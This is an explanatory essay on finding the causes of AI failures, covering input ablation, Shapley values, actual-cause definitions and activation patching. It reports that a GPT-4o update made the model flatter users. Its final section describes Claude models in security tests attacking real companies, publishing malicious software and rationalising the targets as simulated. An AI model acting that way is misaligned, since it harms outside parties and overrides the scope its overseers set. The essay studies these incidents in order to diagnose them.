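Redundant passages are probably common, since documents retrieved to answer the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Joint causes may also explain a failure in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. Each change in this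 update had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI did not report testing different combinations of the changes, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Anthropic reports that its limit on the length of Claude Code's replies hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. Removing one line at a time from the full instructions can reveal a joint cause like this one, but it would miss a harmful line that had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the instructions.

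Adding one component to a context with none of the suspects has the opposite weakness to removing one from the full context. It misses A and B when both are needed to cause the failure, though it finds them when either is enough. Running both tests on 20 lines takes 42 conditions, including the full set and the empty one. This still misses some failures, such as one that either of two separate pairs of lines can cause.

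### Testing combinations

A factorial design tests every combination of the suspected components. With two passages there are four conditions, as in the table. If f is the failure rate with the passages in brackets, the interaction is

interaction = f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction between two passages is how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. It is zero if their effects add up. Here it is 30 − 30 − 30 + 5 = −25 points if either passage is enough to cause the failure, and 30 − 5 − 5 + 5 = +25 if both are needed. Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating the effect of removing one passage, because it combines the random variation of four failure rates. With 200 runs in each condition, the 95% interval is about ±11 points when either passage is enough, compared with ±9 for removing one passage.

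Each extra component doubles the number of conditions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) had four components and tested only eight of the 16 combinations, those with an even number switched on. This design keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs. However, it can't distinguish the interaction of one pair from that of the other two components, so it suits a developer who mainly wants to know which components matter.

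In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the model evaluating its own work). On questions that require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components over ten repetitions.

In the first repetition, reflection lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 when the agent had only tools, but raised it from 0.217 to 0.271 when the agent also had structured reasoning. A test that changed one component at a time could have found reflection either harmful or helpful, depending on which other components the agent had. Much of this reversal was apparently chance. Over ten repetitions, reflection still lowered the score by 0.040 with tools alone, but raised it by only 0.005 with both tools and structured reasoning.

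Interactions mattered less overall than these examples suggest. A model that added up the five components' effects explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and including interactions between pairs made its predictions worse. But the high percentage mostly reflects the large benefit of tools, and the smaller effects could still depend on one another. Liu's conclusion that developers can assess the components independently therefore goes too far.

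### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a total effect among the components that produced it. Imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the failure rate rises when each one arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. For n components,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

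where S runs over every set of components that excludes i, and |S| is the number of components in S.

Two passages can be added in only two orders. If either passage alone is enough to cause the failures, A adds 25 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it comes first and 25 points when it comes second. A and B each average 12.5 points in both cases. These values divide the credit fairly and sum to the correct total of 25, but the shop can't use them to determine whether it has to remove one passage or both to stop the failures.

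Shah included Shapley values in Causal Agent Replay because redrawing one step at a time can't divide responsibility among several steps. He tested the method on an artificial three-step run built to fail only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless step a value near zero. The values summed to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

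That total implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, since redrawing both steps leaves a failure rate of 0.3² = 0.09. Redrawing only one step while the other stays wrong lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two single-step effects therefore sum to 1.4, well over the true total.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. An exact calculation needs the failure rate for every set of components: 32 sets for five components and more than a million for 20. Shah therefore samples random orders and stops at a preset limit. Even 100 orders of 20 steps require 2,100 failure rates, or 42,000 runs at 20 runs each. Reusing a rate when the same set comes up again would save runs, but Shah avoids this because it would make the results look more certain than they are.

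It is often more useful to look for the smallest set of changes that removes the failure. If the failure occurs only when both passages are present, removing either A or B prevents it. If either passage can cause the failure on its own, both must be removed. The shop can find the smallest set by testing single removals first, then pairs, then larger sets.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, compared these methods on simulated payment problems, in which an agent loses money because messages between financial systems arrive late or not at all. He planted the faults, so he knew the true causes, and added harmless faults as distractors:

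| Planted cause | Cases | Repairing one message at a time | Smallest set | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 169 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, both needed | 126 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, either enough | 70 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so Sharma could replay each case exactly and needed only one run per combination. With a language model, each combination would require many runs, and the methods would sometimes be wrong.

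### The but-for test

Redundant causes are an old problem in philosophy and law. Courts often ask whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. An ablation applies the same test to an input. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, then by this test neither caused the fire.

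The test also fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces the effect before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw.

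Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's simpler version of 2015 has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. If the supposed cause had been different, and some other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

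The second condition solves the puzzle of the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever actual facts we hold fixed, the bottle still breaks if he doesn't throw.

Preemption can also happen in an agent. Suppose the shop's agent opens help pages one by one and stops when it finds a refund period. It reads the outdated passage A and never opens B, which has the same mistake. If the shop removed only A, the answer would still be wrong, because the agent would go on to read B. But if the shop removes A and blocks B, so that B stays unread, as in the original run, the agent gives the right answer, which shows that A caused the failure.

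If both passages are in the context from the start and either is enough to cause the failure, no such fact separates them. Under the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. Under the earlier definitions, each passage is a cause, because those definitions also let us suppose that the other passage was absent. If the failure requires both passages, each one is a cause under all three definitions.

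What counts as a cause under the definition depends on which facts the investigator includes in the model. If the model of the forest fire also records whether the match, the lightning or both started it, the lightning becomes a cause by itself even under the 2015 version. Halpern considers this an advantage because it lets us ask how the fire came about. It also means that two investigators can disagree without either making a mistake. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

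The definition also assumes that the circumstances fully determine the outcome, which is not true of a model that picks tokens at random. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds a probabilistic method on the 2015 version.

### Actual causes in a team of agents

*CausalFlow* cites Halpern and Pearl as inspiration, but it computes its score by replacing only one step at a time. This is a but-for test, so it can miss two errors when each is enough to cause the failure on its own.

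Lyu and colleagues applied this idea more fully. They divided the intermediate outputs of the programming system MetaGPT into 12 features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the choice of programming language. For each task that MetaGPT had solved, they had a language model write realistic errors into one feature, and then into combinations of up to five. They looked for the smallest combinations that made the final program fail, using at most 100 runs per task.

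Some features mattered mostly by themselves. The problem statement was the only feature in 97.1% of the harmful combinations that included it. But 78.8% of the harmful combinations that included the programming language also included at least one other feature, so testing one feature at a time would have missed them.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that failures can come from subtle incompatibilities between features that each seem correct, and that developers should check for these. Their evidence is indirect, because the experiment corrupted every feature in the combination. The results may instead show that one feature can compensate for an error in another. For example, if the stated language is wrong but the implementation plan is clearly written for Python, the system may still produce a correct program unless an error in the plan also obscures which language to use.

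They then ranked the features, giving a weight of 1 to a feature that caused a failure alone, 1/4 to each member of a pair, 1/9 to each member of a group of three, and so on. To test the ranking, they improved three features by hand in each of 216 failed runs. Improving the three highest-ranked features repaired 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% for three random features and 39.4% for the three longest. The random choice also controls for the benefit of a second attempt, so the result is good evidence that the ranking is useful. Like the earlier corrections by hand, it doesn't show that the highest-ranked features had caused each failure.

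The analysis used about 25 million tokens and took 8 to 12 hours for each pairing of model and dataset.

### From failure rates to a single run

Even when only one input is under suspicion, its effect on the failure rate doesn't show whether it was needed for a particular failure. Removing the line "always leave the customer satisfied" cut the shop's rate of forbidden refund promises from 15% to 6%. Pearl's probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that a run that failed with the line would not have failed without it. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*,

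PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

where x means that the line was present, y that the run failed, and y′ₓ′ that it would not have failed without the line.

The two failure rates are enough to give a minimum. Out of 1,000 runs, 150 fail with the line and 60 would fail without it. At most, all 60 are among the 150. The other 90 failures, or 60% of the 150, would then not have occurred without the line. If p₁ is the failure rate with the line and p₀ the rate without it,

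PN ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.60

The true PN could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It is exactly 60% if the line never prevents a failure. If the line also prevents some failures, PN would be higher, because some of the 60 runs would then succeed with the line.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity (PN) is then above one half. A smaller increase doesn't prove that PN is below one half, because the calculation gives only a minimum value for PN.

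The bound requires several assumptions:

- **No confounding.** Runs with and without the line must otherwise be comparable. The shop's ablation ensures this by using the same tickets.
- **Accurate rates.** With 1,000 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the bound goes from about 47% to 70%.
- **A typical failure.** The 60% applies to a failure picked at random from these tickets. Suppose Tuesday's ticket fails 90% of the time with the line and 80% without it. The bound for that ticket is only 11%.
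- **A definite answer.** There must be a fact about how each run would have turned out without the line, including the random choice of tokens.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a language model. Tian and Pearl note that applying such bounds to decisions means treating chance as ignorance of fixed conditions. They add that this suits a patient's genes better than a process that is random in itself. Reruns don't measure PN directly. In the earlier experiment with 200 tickets, 22 of the 30 that failed with the line succeeded without it. Some of those 22 might also have succeeded on a second attempt with the line, so the result doesn't establish that PN is 22/30, or 73%.

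We can sometimes learn more from logs and experiments together than from either alone. In a hypothetical lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, 1.6% of patients in an experiment die with a drug and 1.4% die without it, which suggests a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, as did 28 of 1,000 non-users. If nobody had taken the drug, the experiment's 1.4% death rate implies 28 deaths among these 2,000 people. The non-users already account for all 28, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and PN is 100%.

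For the shop's stored notes, the same calculation shows only that PN is between 0 and 100%. Failures stayed at 150 when the shop removed the notes, so the notes may have caused none of the 100 failures in which they were present, or they may have caused some or all of those failures and prevented equally many in other runs.

### What "root cause" can mean

When passages A and B are both needed, at least 83% of the wrong refund periods (1 − 5/30) would not have occurred without A, and the same is true of B. These probabilities of necessity add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of the blame. The failure rates give no reason to single out either passage as the root cause.

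Research on agents usually decides which error to blame by convention. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both acknowledge that correcting any of several errors might have saved a run, and both choose the earliest. This rule can't choose between two passages that enter the context together. It may also give no answer when either of two errors is enough to cause the failure, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

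*DeFA* uses a different rule. Its judge model checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at each suspected step, then compares how directly the candidates explain the failure. In one example, the judge model selects step 16, where an agent compares two film rankings, rather than step 12, where another agent retrieves the table of rankings, or step 19, which gives the resulting count.

*DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error on the grounds that it is the most actionable point for a repair. Aiming for the most actionable point is right, but the earliest error isn't always the easiest to repair. A bug in Anthropic's Claude Code made the model forgetful, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so the failure required both the faulty code and the idle hour. Anthropic called the bug the root cause, which makes sense because the company could fix its code but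 couldn't stop users from taking breaks.

A method can also identify only the causes that its designers included. In one of Sharma's examples, a customer's payment went through, but the confirmation message was lost. The agent checked twice, found no confirmation and closed the case, so the customer never received the goods. A method that could change only the agent's actions identified those actions as the cause in every case where lost or late messages had caused the loss. Repairing those actions recovered none of the money that repairing the messages would have saved.

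When failures require both A and B, removing either passage would prevent the same ones. But B is correct, and customers who want an exchange need it, so the shop should correct A. If a payment company publishes A and won't change it, the shop could tell the assistant in its instructions that refunds and exchanges have different deadlines. The model's developer might instead see the root cause as a tendency to trust old help pages over current instructions, and try to change that through training. If either passage alone is enough to cause a failure, the shop has to correct both.

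## Intervening inside the network

A developer who suspects that a model follows old help pages instead of current instructions may want to know where inside the model this happens. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Its layers update these lists in sequence, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons transform it at a single token. Investigators who can run the model can record its activations or change them during a run. As with inputs, recording shows which activations are associated with the failure, but investigators have to change them to test whether they affect it.

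### Information that is present but may not be used

If a probe, like those Zheng and colleagues used to find faulty steps in transcripts, works on new examples, the model's activations contain the information the probe reads. But the model may not use that information.

Two early lines of work tested directly whether language models use the information in their activations. In 2020, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by changing individual neurons and attention heads. They used causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate steps. Amnesic probing, from about the same time, removes a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. In the amnesic probing experiments, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

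In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer the prompt supported in at least 96.9% of the 80 questions, but the models answered only 35% to 52.5% correctly.

They then compared Qwen2.5-7B's activations for pairs of opposite questions and found the main direction (a fixed combination of activation values) in which the activations differed. Removing this direction shrank the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the two questions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The output therefore depends on the main direction, but that direction alone does not control the answer, since pushing the activations along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

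Copying the whole activation from a matching question that agreed with common sense had a larger effect, correcting 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. But this copy took place near the end of the model's 28 layers, where replacing the whole activation is close to pasting in the other question's answer.

### Four ways to change an activation

| Operation | New value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero means "no information" |
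| Mean ablation | The average over many inputs | The average is neutral |
| Patching, or resample ablation | The value from another input | The other input differs only in the respect under study |
| Direction removal | The same activation without its component along one direction | The information lies along that direction |

For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, direction removal gives

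h′ = h − (v · h)v

Patching an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether that activation is enough to prevent the failure. Patching in the other direction tests whether the failed run's activation is enough to cause the failure.

These operations can remove very different amounts of a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. If a neuron has the value a on a true statement and a′ on a matching false one, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

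λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 for the true statement, −1 for the false one, and 0 at the midpoint, where nothing distinguishes the two. Suppose the neuron's value is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as a real false statement would be. If the values were 3 and −3, setting the neuron to zero would remove the signal exactly. Two investigators who both report that they "ablated" a neuron may therefore have done quite different things.

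### A decoded direction that was not the cause

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a temporary failure during training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranked the correct name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving over the same period.

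A simple decoder found a direction in the activations that separated repeated from unrepeated names. This information about repetition was an obvious possible cause of the errors, but subtracting the direction lowered accuracy to 29.0% at normal strength and 23.0% at four times that strength. Subtracting random directions, or a direction from a decoder trained on shuffled labels, changed accuracy little.

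Dahiya and Blondin fitted the direction on the same 300 prompts they used for the test, and the drop at normal strength was only about eight prompts, so the evidence that the direction helps the model is modest. But if the direction had caused the error, removing it should have raised accuracy.

Other interventions came closer to the cause. Using separate prompts, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 attention heads because removing them helped. They replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. In one test, this raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 1.09, while doing the same to 200 control sets of heads with similar properties changed the relative score by between −0.02 and 0.06. In a separately trained copy of the model, the advantage was tiny, at 0.319 against 0.316 for the best control set.

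Changing only the name that these heads read at its first mention lowered the original name's score by 2.03 and raised the new name's score by 2.26, which is strong evidence that the heads copy names.

Copying explained only part of the failure. The fully trained model has another head that suppresses the repeated name, and transplanting that head's learned parameters into the early model raised accuracy to 68.7%. The failure therefore had two possible repairs, and its cause could equally well be described as harmful copying or missing suppression.

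### Restoring part of a correct run

A model that answers a question correctly sometimes fails when the question is harmlessly reworded. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an internal change could undo such failures in Qwen3-32B. They chose to intervene on the attention output in layer 54 at the last token before they collected 250 new multiple-choice questions. The model failed on 27 of the 621 rewordings they could test. For each failure, they took the difference between the attention output on the original question and on the rewording, and added it to the output on the rewording.

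The corrections rescued 13 of the 27 failures. Random changes of the same size, four for each failure, rescued none in 108 attempts, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. But only the location and the selection rule were fixed in advance. Each correction came from the model's successful run on the same question, so a developer with no successful version of the input could not compute it.

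The correction might also have worked just by carrying the letter of the right answer. Hu and colleagues checked this by rotating the answer options and borrowing corrections from other questions with the same correct letter. A question's own correction rescued 16 of 37 failures, while borrowed corrections succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts and random changes in none. The letter therefore explains at most a small part of the rescues, at least as far as the borrowed corrections capture it.

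The edit showed no clear average benefit across all rewordings, including those the model answered correctly. An earlier test had found this, which led the researchers to concentrate on failures, and the new questions gave the same result. The edit also undoes the benefit of rewordings that make the right answer more likely.

### Effects that are real but not specific

Random controls can show that part of a network matters without showing that it does what investigators think it does. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that respond to grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In six models, they selected the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on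 matching grammatical ones, then set those features to zero.

If a set of features really detects grammatical errors, removing it should make ungrammatical sentences more probable than removing the same number of random features would. Removing the set should hardly change the probability of grammatical sentences, and should change it less than it changes the probability of ungrammatical ones.

The features often passed the first test, but they passed all three with statistical significance for only one of 13 types of grammatical error, and only in GPT-2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the selected features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, whereas removing random features lowered it by 0.02. But removing the selected features also raised the log probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The features evidently affect the probability the model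 assigns to sentences in general.

A developer diagnosing a failure can make the same mistake. If removing some features stops the shop's assistant from promising forbidden refunds, the developer should check whether the assistant still grants the permitted ones.

### When other parts compensate

Removing part of a network can have little effect, even if that part is normally important, because later parts can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for many individual attention heads in another model, though it was usually incomplete.

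In GPT-2, three heads help produce "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the small change to eight backup heads. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

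This is the problem of the two help passages that can each cause the same failure, and the reply is again to test combinations. Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by

growth = size of its effect after removing the main heads − size of its effect in the intact model

A backup head scores high because it matters much more after the main heads are removed. This score separated the known backups from other heads with a result of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the result to 0.40, so the method finds backups for particular heads.

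Ahmad and colleagues doubt that ablation switches anything on. They argue that many compensating parts are counterweights, which already oppose a signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, and the part appears to come to the rescue. In their account, a part's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where own is its contribution at dose 0 and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 parts they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well. The pattern held only within the range of doses that real inputs produce, which is a good reason to test several moderate doses instead of a single extreme one.

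### Activations that never occur naturally

An edited activation may be unlike any the model produces on its own. Similarly, combining one person's height with another's weight can describe a body that nobody has, even though both numbers are ordinary. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that replacing individual numbers in an activation will eventually produce an unnatural one for almost any pattern of natural activations. They also observed unnatural activations with three common intervention methods.

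Some departures do no harm. If a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the layer's result is unchanged. Other departures can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. Grant and colleagues' partial remedy trains the method that constructs the edits to keep them closer to natural activations.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks for this problem by flagging edited activations that lie far from the usual range. It classifies a flagged edit as harmful if the edit's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. The warning is useful, but an edit that works for the right reason would also have a large effect.

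### Rescue by a different route

The hardest objection to answer is that an edit can produce the right answer through a mechanism the model never uses on real inputs, so that the failure disappears even though its cause is untouched. Makelov and colleagues constructed an example in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some edits activated them. Switching a pathway off then showed whether a successful edit had depended on it.

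Distance from natural activations did not reliably separate genuine successes from edits that worked through a hidden pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because the hidden-pathway edits tended to be closer to natural activations. The measure that *reward-lens* uses scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks, where 0.5 is guessing.

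Edits optimised by an algorithm to change the answer were especially unreliable. In the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of their successes relied on the planted pathways whenever those pathways involved visibly abnormal activity. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers cut this share to below 5%.

After the edit, Liu and Chen's own test keeps later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A large loss suggests that the edit worked through an unnatural route. In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the cases where standard edits succeeded.

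That encouraging figure covers only one kind of hidden route. The test caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases that pushed single neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

### Where a failure arises and which input to change

Internal interventions can locate an input's influence within the computation. Suppose the shop runs its assistant on an open model with 40 layers and has it write "refund" or "decline" before each reply. With the line "always leave the customer satisfied", this decision is wrong on 15% of tickets, and with a neutral line of equal length it is wrong on 7%. The shop copies activations from the neutral version into the original, one layer and position at a time (the figures are invented):

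| Layer | Copied at the line's own tokens | Copied at the last token before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 15% |
| 20 | 11% | 12% |
| 35 | 15% | 7% |

At layer 5, the line's influence is still at its own tokens. By layer 35, it has reached the token where the model decides, so the model's developer could look between those layers for the heads that moved it. Removing the line from the context would not show where in the network this happens.

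But the shop could run this experiment only because it had already found, by ablating inputs, a version of the input that failed less often. Patching requires both that version and the original. An internal edit also can't show exactly what a change to the text will do. Hu and colleagues copied the last token's whole activation at layer 54 from reworded questions into the originals. The effect on the model's preference for the right answer differed by 0.39 points on average from the effect of the full rewording, which averaged 1.15 points.

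Most of these experiments also concern a single word or letter. In a 40-step agent run, a developer would first need to restart from different points to find the decision worth examining. If the shop uses a hosted model and cannot access its activations, it can still delete the line.

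## Two investigations of harmful agent behaviour

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each investigated why Claude models had acted against real companies and people during security tests. Both organisations read the models' written reasoning, then edited the transcripts and continued the runs. The edited runs led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation.

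Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They measure whether a model could be misused for cyberattacks, so the models run without the safeguards that block such work in released products. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open.

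Each incident involved a different model. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into a system belonging to an unrelated organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

### What the transcripts suggested

Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In their written reasoning, the models often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic therefore concluded in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

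That explanation treats a model's stated reason as the cause of its behaviour. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) raised two other possible explanations. One was motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said it still had to test these ideas by resampling.

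By September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had withdrawn the July claim, conceding that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said about them. AISI had been more cautious about a separate incident in its own tests. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

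Anthropic changed its mind partly because Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence very differently outside the run. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

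This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, which the original model could ignore. They also hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access, and that statement made it reasonable to expect a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to publishing the software, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when it published. The answers also depended on the supposed reader. Describing the question as a private note raised the share that acknowledged possible harm from 13% to 27%, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model had concluded.

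### Changing the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5's stated belief explained its actions, Anthropic restarted the run at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. It edited or added a tool result to make the system look more real or more simulated, for instance by including certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns. When given evidence that the system was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share of continuations in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%.

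If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, this second figure should have fallen. It did not, so the July explanation is wrong, at least in its simple form.

But the model can say that a system might be real without concluding that the attack will hurt someone. After some continuations, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 10% of unedited continuations and 17% of those with evidence of a real system. These figures combine this restart point with an earlier one, and their error bars overlap. The edits changed what the model wrote about the target much more than its answers about harm, so the results don't show what it would do if it were convinced that it was causing harm.

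Anthropic came closer to testing that with a stronger edit, which added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Doubt alone had not stopped the model. It may have needed near certainty before it would stop, or it may have been looking for an excuse to continue, which the added line removed.

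Anthropic also used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. At 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent content. Like a probe, the tool can't show whether the model used the information.

### What stopped Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 recognised from the start that it was attacking a real company. Its reasoning treated the company as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic tested two kinds of edit, one concerning whether the company was real and the other whether the model had permission:

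| Edit to the transcript | Any action against the company | Actions beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real gave the model no new information, so its small effect is unsurprising. The percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per condition. If that is the sample size, the interval around the two-point drop extends about 19 points in each direction, so the business record could have had a moderate effect. The drop to 23% is too large to be due to chance.

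The message in the user's turn was more forceful than the notice and came from a different source. Giving both the same wording would show whether the source mattered.

The answers to Anthropic's first follow-up question would have been misleading on their own. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to attack the company, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. In replays, the question of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

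### A model that stopped by luck

The internal research model seemed to behave better than the others. After its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

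In this transcript the model stopped after it identified the target as real, but it rarely did so when Anthropic restarted the run from that point. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one lowered the rate to zero, so the real name did make the model more likely to stop.

Anthropic then wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling:

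| Beginning of the reasoning | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| No prefill | 5.5% |
| Neutral text | 14% |
| Statement that the target is real | 100% |
| Statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |

The neutral text, a placebo edit, raised the rate by 8.5 points, so the statement that the target was real accounts for 86 of the 94.5 points gained. The result shows what the model does once its own reasoning includes that statement, but not how often the model would reach that conclusion unaided.

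How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If every ten further actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If continuing once makes the model likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also edited the task, adding an instruction that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment was broken. When Anthropic restarted the model from around the time its target failed, the model gave up within four turns in every continuation. So the attack probably would not have happened if the model had had a way to stop. When Anthropic restarted the model from a later point, as it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of continuations.

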